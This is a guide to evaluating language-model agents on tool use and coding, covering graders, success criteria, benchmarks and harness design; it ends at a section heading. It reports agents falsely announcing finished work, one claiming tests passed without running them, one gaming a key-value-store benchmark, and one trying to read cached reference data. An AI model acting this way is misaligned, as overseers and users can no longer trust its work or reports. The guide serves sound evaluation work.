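# How to score tool use and code execution by language model agents

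## What an agent run records and what can be checked in it

A language model agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out a task by sending requests to other software and reading the results. It might look up a customer's order, change a record in a database, edit a file or run a program. Developers and researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and checking, usually with a program, whether each task was done correctly. An agent run leaves more to check than a chatbot's answer to a single question, which is one piece of text. It leaves several outputs, any of which can be wrong even when the others look correct: a log of everything the agent requested, often a changed database or folder of files, sometimes working code, and a closing message to the user.

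### Tools, calls and the loop

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, define function calling, also known as tool use, as a model's ability to invoke external functions in response to a user's query. To do that the model needs a description of each function, the tool schema. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, prescribes a common form for it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the main parts: a unique name, a description in ordinary language, and a specification of the parameters in JSON, a text format for structured data. In that form, a tool for sending text messages might look like this:

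```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Send a text message to a phone number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "phone_number": { "type": "string" },
      "content": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["phone_number", "content"]
  }
}
```

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run one of these functions with particular arguments:

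```json
{ "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": { "phone_number": "+15550142", "content": "Running late" } }
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes the request, and other software runs the function. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model responds with text or with one or more calls. The application runs any calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop repeats until the model responds without requesting another call. It also stops if the model reaches its output limit or refuses to continue, so the end of a run is not evidence that the agent finished the job. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* adds that each call has its own identifier, which links it to its result, so anyone reading the log can match the two even when the model made several calls at once.

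A tool call can fail in two ways under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A protocol error means that the request itself was bad, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. An execution error comes from the tool, for instance because it was given a date in the past or a service is down. Under the protocol, applications should pass execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A good run may therefore include several failed calls.

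Calls can also depend on one another. In the protocol's shopping cart example, one call creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must supply whenever it adds an item. The identifier is created during the run, so nobody can write down the exact later calls in advance.

Code execution takes the same form. A tool for running shell commands has a schema like any other, and its main argument is the command. But that command is itself a program, so one call may do as much as twenty ordinary calls. Conversely, *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built at Apple, converts every ordinary tool call into a snippet of Python and executes it. Calling tools and running code therefore differ little technically, but the difference matters for scoring. Two pieces of code are harder for a program to compare than two phone numbers, because they may do exactly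 the same thing with hardly a line in common.

### Steps and turns

In an example run from ToolSandbox, a user wants to send a text message but doesn't mention that the phone's cellular service is off. The agent asks for the missing details, then looks up the contact, calls the messaging tool and gets a connection error. It switches the service on, sends the message again and reports back.

A step is one action by the agent. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. The agent's opening question is thus a turn of one step. After the user replies, the agent takes a turn of five steps: four calls (the lookup, the failed attempt, the switch and the second attempt) and the report. Long turns and many turns make a task hard for different reasons, and Lu and colleagues use one label for scenarios that need several tool calls and another for scenarios that need several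 messages from the user, whose first request is ambiguous or leaves something out.

Papers use "turn" in different ways, which can confuse readers who compare them. Lu and colleagues report an average of 13.9 turns and 3.80 tool calls per test case, so they evidently use "turn" to mean something closer to a single message.

### Tasks, trajectories and graders

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tool-calling benchmarks, formally describes a task with four parts: a user's request *q*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of available tools *A*, and an expected outcome *o*, which is the success criterion. The state is the contents of the environment at a given moment, such as its databases, files or code repository. In the messaging task, *q* is the request to send a text, *s*₀ includes the setting that keeps cellular service off, *A* holds the tools for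 contacts, messages and settings, and *o* is a sent message with the right number and content. If *s*₀ had cellular service on, the same request would be a different and much easier task.

When the agent works on the task it produces a trajectory, the full record of the run. In slightly tidied notation:

τ = (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ)

Each *a* is an action by the agent, and the *s* after it is the resulting state. The conversation log contains the messages, calls and results but not the states, so whoever builds the test has to capture the states separately.

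A grader E maps a run τ to a verdict, with E(τ) = 1 for a pass and E(τ) = 0 for a fail. It can be a program, a person or a model judge, which is a language model that applies written criteria. Many graders compare the run with a reference solution that someone has shown to complete the task. The reference solution can be a sequence of calls, a patch (a set of edits to existing code) or a script. In work on code, people also call the reference solution the gold patch.

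The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, records the run and calls the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the evaluation harness, to distinguish it from the agent harness, or scaffold, which turns a model into an agent by passing on its tool calls and returning the results. Any score measures the model and its scaffold together.

### Four kinds of evidence

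A grader can inspect the calls the agent made, the final state of the environment, how the agent's code behaves when it runs, and the text of the answer.

Calls are the quickest to check, since a program can read the model's request without running anything. In the messaging example, it would look for a call to the messaging tool with the right number and text. The run contains that call twice, and the first attempt failed with a connection error. A grader that checked only for the call would also pass an agent that stopped after the first attempt.

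The messaging database shows whether the message was sent. Similarly, in Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some mistakes leave no trace in the final state. For example, an agent might send the message and then tell the user that it could not, or read a customer's private record before issuing a correct refund.

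An edited code file is part of the final state, but its text does not show whether the program works. The grader therefore also runs the program and checks whether it does what it should, usually with tests.

Some tasks, such as answering a question about last quarter's revenue, produce only text and don't change a database. If there is a single correct figure, a program can search the answer for it. Evaluators usually need people or a model judge to assess a research report or the tone of a support conversation.

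Practical graders often check both the calls an agent makes and the state it leaves behind. In their messaging scenario, Lu and colleagues require two particular calls, a changed phone setting, and a stored message. The message's phone number must match exactly, but its text can match loosely.

### From comparing text to running code

All this evidence is supposed to establish functional correctness, meaning that the agent did what the user asked, regardless of its wording or the route it took. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent may finish the same task with different tools, with the same tools in a different order, or by trial and error.

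At the start of the 2020s, most researchers in code generation scored a model's program by comparing its text with a reference solution. They checked for an exact match or used a similarity measure such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that such measures cannot account for the enormous number of different programs that do the same thing.

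Similarity to a reference solution doesn't show whether code is correct. One of the paper's example problems asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the reference solution is `[i + 1 for i in l]`. Changing the plus to a minus leaves the text almost identical but makes the result wrong for every non-empty list. A longer version that loops through the list and appends each new number is correct, though it shares little text with the reference.

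Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for their model's solutions and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect solutions often scored higher than correct ones.

Chen and colleagues' alternative was HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. Researchers working on code translation and on turning pseudocode into code already scored code this way, and Chen and colleagues argued for doing the same with functions that a model writes from a description. They added that human developers judge code in much the same way.

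Passing the tests is evidence that code is functionally correct, but not proof. Seven or eight tests cover only a sample of a function's behavior, so they can miss a bug. They can also reject a correct solution over a detail the task never specified.

### The main benchmarks

A benchmark is a published collection of tasks with its own grader. Component tests score one ability, such as choosing a function and filling in its arguments, while scenario benchmarks score a whole task from request to outcome. Five families of benchmarks are common in work on tool use and code. Their maintainers revise them, sometimes heavily, so identifying a benchmark requires both its name and its version.

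- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), now at V4, began as a component test of single function calls, and UC Berkeley's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists the later additions: functions contributed by companies and open-source projects in V2, tasks with several turns and steps in V3, and web search, memory and sensitivity to format in V4.
- The tau-bench series, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents that must follow a written policy while a second language model plays the customer, a set-up that *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, describes in brief. Sierra's *tau3-bench*, from March 2026, has 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking settings, and in the newest member of the series, by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, the task is to build such an agent.
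- SWE-bench gives an agent a real software repository and a reported problem, then runs the repository's tests on the agent's patch. The 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified were long the usual choice, but in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro from Scale AI, which has 731 public tasks in four languages according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, also count DeepSWE among the common end-to-end coding benchmarks.
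- Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presented version 2.0 with 89 tasks, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, continually repair, add and retire tasks.
- *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks that draw on 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. The requests do not name the tools, and Scale Labs scores the factual claims in the agent's final answer.

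### False passes and false fails

A grader's verdict can differ from the truth. Vaghasiya and colleagues take the truth to be the judgment of experts who have read the whole record of the run, and write it H(τ). The grader is right about a run when E(τ) = H(τ). Otherwise it has made one of two errors:

| | Experts judge the run correct | Experts judge the run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | right verdict | false pass |
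| Grader fails it | false fail | right verdict |

Many papers use "false positive" for a false pass and "false negative" for a false fail. A grader that accepts the flight agent's announcement without checking for a reservation gives a false pass whenever no reservation exists. A grader that requires the contact lookup to come before the change to the phone's settings gives a false fail if the agent does them in the opposite order, since the message gets sent either way. A benchmark with equal numbers of each error gives the right average score for an agent but is still wrong about which tasks the agent can do.

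H(τ) is not always obvious, either. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, the 2025 version of the series, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, though Anthropic says the customer came out better off. Someone who cares about the customer's result would call that a false fail, but someone checking whether the agent keeps to the intent of a policy might well accept the verdict. We can't tell from the trajectory alone which of them is right.

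## Deciding what counts as success

An evaluator can settle many disagreements of this kind before any agent starts work by writing the success criterion as separate conditions and naming the evidence that will decide each one. Anthropic suggests testing the written criterion by checking whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

### A customer with two orders

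A customer of an online shop asks an agent to cancel order A and send order B to a new address. Both orders are pending, and the customer paid for both by credit card.

The shop's policy is adapted from the retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark in the tau-bench series. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It may cancel or change only pending orders, and it must check the order's status first. A cancellation needs a reason. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. Afterwards it must confirm the changes and mention that a card refund takes five to seven business days.

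The reference solution has five calls:

```
1. find_customer(email="dana@example.com")
2. read_order("A")
3. read_order("B")
4. cancel_order("A", reason="no longer needed")
5. update_address("B", "48 Elm Street, Denver 80203")
```

This list is not yet a success criterion. An agent that reads B before A serves the customer just as well, and an agent could make all five calls without ever asking for the yes. The criterion has seven conditions:

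| Condition | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|
| 1. Order A is cancelled, with the reason the customer gave | Final state |
| 2. Order B has the new delivery address | Final state |
| 3. Apart from A's refund, nothing else is different, including B's items, the customer's default address and all other orders | Starting state compared with final state |
| 4. The agent has told the customer that A is cancelled, when the refund will arrive and where B is going | The agent's messages |
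| 5. The agent identified the customer before discussing or changing an order | Messages and calls, in order |
| 6. The agent read each order's status before changing it | Calls and their results, in order |
| 7. The agent listed both changes and the customer said yes before either one happened | Messages, and their place relative to calls 4 and 5 |

Condition 3 is easy to forget. An agent might well change the default address in the customer's profile along with the address on order B, and a grader that checked only the two orders would still pass the agent. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks, specifies both the required state and side effects that must not occur. For a retail return, these side effects include a refund for the wrong item and a duplicate support ticket.

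Yao and colleagues' grader would cover the first four conditions. It passes a run if the final database is identical to the reference database and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be sufficient, since an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench. Cao and colleagues relied partly on model judges, so the range includes the judges' mistakes.

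### Why state outranks the agent's report

The agent will normally announce that it has cancelled A and redirected B, so a grader could decide conditions 1 and 2 by reading the announcement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, argue that it should not. Veritas is a system in which a coding agent writes graders for tasks that come without one. The coding agent first receives a list of the evidence that the grader will have, along with three rules:

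- Every check must rest on evidence in the list.
- If a comparison of the starting and final states can decide a requirement, that comparison decides it. The trajectory counts only for what the state cannot show.
- A requirement that nothing in the list can show stays unchecked.

The second rule exists because the trajectory is the easiest evidence to fake. An agent can write that it cancelled order A without doing so. Tool results are better evidence than the agent's statements because the environment produces them. But a successful result describes only the moment of that call, and a later call can undo the change.

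False reports are common. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench's public leaderboard. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's closing message announced a completed action and admitted no problem. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state. Advani classified the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The method can also count runs where the agent truthfully announced one change but got another wrong, so these figures may overstate how often agents announce changes they never made.

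Newer models make the same mistake. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the work was complete, but 233 of those summaries (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them, and suggests that agents that make such reports may believe them.

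The environment's state can also be better evidence than the conversation of whether the agent followed procedure, if the environment keeps a record. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run of a tau2-bench banking task and removed the call that logged the customer's identity check. The customer's date of birth was still in the conversation, and a grader written without Veritas's instructions accepted that as proof of the check and passed the run. The grader written with those instructions looked for the database record and failed the run, as the benchmark's own grader did. The shop in the two-order example keeps no such record, so condition 5 has to be judged from the calls and messages.

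There is little direct measurement of how much the evidence rules help. Zhang and colleagues scored generated graders by their agreement with the benchmark's verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On tau2-bench, Veritas scored 0.79 with the evidence list and its rules, and 0.73 without them. With a different coding agent, two runs of the same set-up differed by 0.08, so the 0.06 drop could be noise. The case for putting state first rests mostly on the argument about faking.

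Removing Veritas's authoring principles, nine short rules for writing a grader, had a much larger effect and cut agreement to 0.25. The principles include checking observable results rather than details the task leaves open, failing a run that does nothing or only claims success, and using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. For order B, that comparison would accept "Elm St." for "Elm Street" but not a different house number. Without the principles, the coding agent added more conditions and rejected more correct runs.

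### Requirements that no evidence can show

If the harness saves the shop's database but not the log of the run, the evaluator has no evidence for conditions 4 to 7. It's best to save the log. Without it, it's better to list the four conditions as unchecked than to guess at them from the database, so that readers know a pass means only that the database ended up right. For example, assuming that the customer agreed because the order is cancelled would pass every agent that cancelled it without asking.

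Inventing a check can also cause a grader to fail correct solutions. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. Zhang and colleagues had two other companies' coding agents write graders for it without seeing the answer. Each grader required an exact match with an answer its coding agent had guessed or computed from its own rule, and both rejected the correct solution. Veritas's graders checked the format and whether each position held a cysteine, the amino acid at every labeled position in the examples. They passed the correct solution, but they would also pass a well-formed list of the wrong cysteines. A score from such a grader is misleading unless it is reported with a note that the grader didn't check whether the answer was correct.

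Declaring what was not checked may not make the grader more accurate. An earlier version of Veritas forced the coding agent to state which evidence each check used and which requirements no evidence could verify. Zhang and colleagues dropped the enforcement because it did not meet their standard for an improvement. The declaration still matters to anyone interpreting the score.

### Harder requests

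Some requests have several valid outcomes. A customer who placed the same order twice may ask the agent to cancel one of the duplicates. A grader with a single reference database would accept only one of the two cancellations, even though either is correct. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring that exactly one of the two orders is cancelled. Yao and colleagues instead wrote the simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that were still ambiguous. This makes a plain database comparison workable, but it leaves out vague requests that a real shop would get. It also can't rule out a solution that nobody foresaw, like the loophole in the flight-booking task.

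An agent should refuse other requests, at least in part. If order A has already left the warehouse, the agent should leave it alone, explain why, and still update order B. Under Veritas's instructions for tau2-bench, a run must fail if it changes the database when the agent should have refused. But an agent that does nothing also leaves order A unchanged, so the grader needs to check the explanation too. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in tau2-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. In 23 of them, the agent also didn't have to provide any information, so doing nothing earned full marks. A benchmark with only valid cancellations would reward an agent that cancels whatever it is asked to. Anthropic recommends testing both situations where an agent should act and ones where it should not.

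If the customer only asks when order B will arrive, the evaluator can use the database to confirm that the agent changed nothing, but has to check the agent's message to see whether the answer was correct. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants to know how much money two different options would save, and the grader looks for 54.04 and 41.64 in the agent's messages. An agent could also guess correctly. If that matters, the evaluator can require that the agent looked up the relevant order, and check its tool calls to see whether it did.

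In the two-order example, the shop's policy, not the customer, requires the agent to check the customer's identity and wait for a yes. Anyone who writes the criterion without reading the policy is likely to get these requirements wrong. In an airline task, a silver member with a basic economy ticket asks to use the full free baggage allowance. Claude Code, writing a grader without the policy, noticed that no basic economy booking in the database had any bags and concluded that the allowance was zero. The policy gives silver members one free bag, so the grader rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's instructions and its library of 19,603 rules, Claude Code found a rule about silver members in ordinary economy and inferred the right number, partly by guesswork, but giving it the policy would have been simpler.

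The agent needs access to the same rules. Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, and it mentions tasks that ask for a script without specifying a file path even though the tests expect a particular one. Hidden tests have the same fault if they require function names that weren't in the task. In the two-order example, the agent has the policy in its instructions, so it is fair to hold it to conditions 5 to 7.

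### The requirement gap and the model gap

Even a careful criterion can leave something out. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper from UC Berkeley, distinguish two ways this happens. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want, *I*, and the requirements they wrote down, *R*. The model gap is the difference between the real world, *W*, and the conditions assumed in testing, *M*. ("Model" here does not mean a language model.) An evaluator *E* accepts an implementation *P* when

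*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

People care about whether *P* satisfies *I* in *W*. Even a mathematical proof that *P* meets *R* under *M* does not establish that.

Leaving the default address out of condition 3 would create a requirement gap. A model gap would arise if orders in the test shop always stayed pending during a conversation, because the real warehouse might ship order A after the agent checks it but before the agent cancels it.

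Krentsel and colleagues' main example has both gaps. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request, and repeatedly improved their speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store handled roughly six times as many operations per second. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the store no longer saved the values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent had made the store keep a 16-byte seed per key and recompute the value on request. The store passed its correctness checks because every value it returned was correct, but it would have been useless with real data, which can't be regenerated from a seed.

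The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap was that the test values were predictable. Krentsel and colleagues point out that fixing one gap does not fix the other. Still, unpredictable test values would probably have been enough to catch this trick. Liu and colleagues recommend them, together with checks such as restarting the store and reading the data back.

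There is also an evaluation gap, which occurs when the grader accepts a result that violates a written requirement under the assumed conditions. For example, a grader might compare order B's street but ignore its zip code. More thorough checking can in principle close this gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open, changing world, because people recognize some requirements only after a system has violated them, and because a more detailed description of the world is still a model. They make an exception for tightly bounded problems, such as whether a circuit adds 8-bit numbers correctly. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) likewise assigns those two gaps to human approval and to evidence from the running system. An evaluator who finds a false pass therefore has to decide whether to repair the criterion, the test environment or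 the grader.

### Matching evidence to the task

*τ²-Bench* (2025) lets each task choose among five kinds of check: a database comparison, assertions about the final state, assertions in ordinary language about the conversation, required information in the agent's messages, and a search for expected calls. The right choice depends on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Evidence that decides | What else to check |
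|---|---|---|
| Choose a function and fill in its arguments | The call | Whether other arguments would be equally correct |
| Change records, as in the two-order example | Starting and final state | Messages and the order of calls, for duties under the policy |
| Reach any one of several valid outcomes | Final state, tested for a property | Unwanted side effects |
| Refuse a forbidden request | Unchanged state together with the agent's explanation | Any part of the request that the policy allows |
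| Answer a question from records | Text of the answer | Unchanged state, and calls if the agent must look the answer up |
| Get a device or service working | Assertions about the final state | Settings that should have stayed the same |
| Write or repair code | Behavior of the code when it runs | Existing functions that should still work |
| Write a research report | Text, assessed by people or a model judge | Sources for the factual claims |

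## Building the evaluation harness

Whatever evidence the criterion calls for, the harness has to produce it, and produce it in the same way for every agent. For one attempt at one task, it does roughly this:

```
env = create(pinned_image, start_state)     # new for every attempt
run = run_agent(model, scaffold, task, tools, limits)
save(run.trajectory, run.stop_reason, env.final_state)
verdict = grade(saved_copies)               # where the agent cannot reach
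```

Each line involves choices that change scores, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Building and resetting the environment

The environment for the two-order task is a shop database and a few tools. A coding task needs an operating system, a repository and every library the repository depends on. Developers usually package all this as a container image, a snapshot from which a computer can start identical, isolated copies. Pinning the environment means fixing the exact version of everything in it, so that a later library update can't change the result.

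*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, divides each task's program into three functions. `load()` declares the task and the hardware it needs, `start()` puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and `evaluate()` scores the output. The agent reads from one folder and writes to another, and the correct answers are in a folder it can't open.

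The clearest sign of a bad build is that the reference solution fails in it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks don't run reliably on Epoch's machines, typically because their tests need network access or their library versions conflict. Epoch runs the other 484, and notes that OpenAI ran only 477 when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Such omissions usually change scores very little. Without the 16 tasks Epoch omits, GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard would be 59.8% instead of 59.9%. Evaluators should still publish the list of omitted tasks, because scores on different subsets aren't strictly comparable.

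The pinned versions eventually have to change. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number, reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

The harness must also restore the starting state before every attempt. If it reused the shop's database, the second agent would find order A already cancelled. The safest method is to replace the container with a new one. Restoring only the database is faster, but it leaves in place anything the agent changed elsewhere.

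Caches are easy to overlook when isolating attempts from one another. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven combinations of model and scaffold on 110 programming tasks in the Unreal game engine. Each attempt had its own container but shared a writable cache with the grading runs, and that cache may have held graphics data compiled from reference solutions. One agent tried to read such data and failed, so no score benefited, but a separate cache would have removed the risk. If a task's result depends on which task ran before it, the runs may be sharing a cache or other state.

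### Presenting the tools

With native function calling, the harness passes the tool schemas through the model provider's interface and gets each call back as a structured object. The harness can instead put the schemas in the prompt and have the model write its calls as text, which a parser reads to extract the function name and arguments. Text works with models that have no native support and allows any format, but a call may fail because of a parsing error.

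Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, measured how much the interface matters. They gave 14 models the same 309 tasks from BFCL V4, once with native JSON calls and once with calls written as a Python script. Three of the results:

| Model | Native JSON calls | Calls written as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
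| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but its average was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models did so badly with it. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of a line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. As a result, GPT-4o leads GPT-5.6-Sol by almost 10 points with one interface and trails it by almost 28 with the other. Patel and colleagues' functions only return their arguments, so the experiment measures how well models write calls, not whether they can finish a task.

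Native calling has limits too. On tasks that needed many independent calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when there were up to 70, but it did so on only 75% of tasks with 72 calls and on none with 100. When it used code instead, it made all 100. A benchmark that required 100 lookups in one step would mostly test the interface.

The notation of the tool descriptions also affects scores. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) wrote tool descriptions and results in JSON and in TOON and TRON, two compact notations meant to save tokens. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on BFCL fell from 88.8% with JSON to 52.7% with TOON, even though it still wrote its calls in JSON, but on another benchmark the same model gained 13 points with TOON. When the five model configurations also had to write their calls in a compact notation, accuracy on tasks with several simultaneous calls fell to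 nearly zero for most combinations of configuration and notation. JSON is the sensible default unless the system the evaluator wants to learn about uses another notation.

In pilot runs, Kutschka and Geiger also found two parser faults. The parser rejected whole responses as malformed when two of their configurations wrote out their reasoning before the call, and when Llama-4-Scout wrapped its response in code-block markers. Either fault would have given entire sets of runs a score of zero without any warning. An evaluator who sees a score near zero should therefore read the raw responses before accepting it. Such a score can be accurate. After the repairs, Llama-4-Scout still scored 0.0% on one benchmark in all three notations, which Kutschka and Geiger attribute to its failure to follow the prompt's instructions.

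A second, more lenient parser can show how much of a score depends on formatting. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ordinary question answering, using a strict parser that requires the answer in the prescribed form and a flexible one that accepts it anywhere in the response. The same comparison would work for tool calls, though the lenient score is relevant only if the real application is equally lenient.

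### The agent's scaffold

The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, determines what input the model receives at each step, which tools it has, and what happens when the conversation grows too long.

Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five competitive scaffolds, and its pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7 ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% in three scaffolds, a spread of 7.2 points. Changing the model inside a single scaffold moved the pass rate by 16.8 points, so they conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the scaffold. But the scaffold can make a bigger difference than those spreads, even on this benchmark. In their full results, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in OpenAI's own Codex and 20.5% in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, a gap of 13.3 points.

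The relative effect of model and scaffold also depends on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (2026) covers 18 models in five scaffolds. For a given model, the median spread across scaffolds was 8.3 points, and for a given scaffold, the median spread across models was 47.9. Among the five highest-scoring models, the scaffold made more difference (9.6 points) than the model did (7.9). Selecting models for their high scores necessarily narrows the spread between them, but these are the models people most want to rank. No scaffold was much better overall, as the averages of the five differed by only 2.5 points. The effect of a scaffold depended on the model it was paired with, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents on physical tasks, changing the scaffold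 moved a model's success rate by up to 12 points.

An evaluator can run every model in the same scaffold, as CAIS does for SWE-bench Pro. That removes one difference between the models, but the scaffold may suit some of them better than others. GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% of the tasks in CAIS's scaffold, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and 50.7% in Codex. An evaluator can instead run each model in its developer's scaffold where possible, as *sudo L7* (2026) does. This is closer to what customers use, but evaluators then can't tell how much of a lead is due to the model. Either way, they should publish the names of both the model and the scaffold with the score.

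### Limits on time, steps and money

Without limits, an agent stuck in a loop could run up costs indefinitely. Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours, and La and colleagues after one. Epoch limits tokens instead, which also caps the cost. It allows 2 million tokens of new text, plus 20 million that the provider can reread cheaply from a cache. A limit on steps is simple to enforce, but it counts a short command and a long program as one step each, and it penalizes scaffolds that split work into small actions. It also makes parser faults more harmful, because each failed parse uses up another step. On one benchmark with many steps, Qwen3-32B used 41% more tokens when it had to write its calls in TOON.

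A spending cap per attempt favors cheaper models. In La and colleagues' experiment, the median cost per attempt was $18.32 for Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting and $2.29 for GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting. A $5 cap would have cut short more than half of Fable 5's attempts and probably few of GPT-5.5's. Such a cap is reasonable when testing for a buyer with a fixed budget, but it is a poor way to find out which model can solve more tasks.

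When a run reaches the limit, evaluators usually stop the agent and grade whatever it has produced. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the 3.8% of runs that reached the limit averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Epoch reminds the agent of its remaining budget after every turn, which gives it a chance to submit something in time. If many runs hit the limit, the benchmark is partly a test of speed, and the evaluator should either raise the limit or report that speed affects the scores.

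### Memory and server load

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its own computing cluster. Its system treated the recommended memory for each task as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so any container that exceeded it was killed immediately. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the limit briefly.

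Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings:

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear difference from baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

The additional memory seems to have had two effects. Up to three times the recommended amount, it mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs it saved would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of data science libraries, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before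 they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two settings don't differ measurably. It also recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

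There is much less evidence about server load. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not measure the effect. Time spent waiting for the model counts toward the time limit just as slow work by the agent does, so it's worth recording the waiting time for each run. Load can also affect grading. In La and colleagues' harness, a reference solution failed one test twice, then passed it on an idle machine.

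### Saving the run

The harness should save the full trajectory, the starting and final states, the reason the run stopped, and the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and grader. An evaluator who finds a bug in the grader can then regrade the old runs without running the agent again.

Records of runs that end abnormally are the easiest to lose. La and colleagues searched their saved trajectories for access to hidden tests or solutions and found none. But the search covered only 1,202 of 1,210 runs, because the other eight had hit the time limit and left no trajectory. Writing the log after every step, instead of at the end, avoids this gap.

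### Keeping the answers and the grader out of reach

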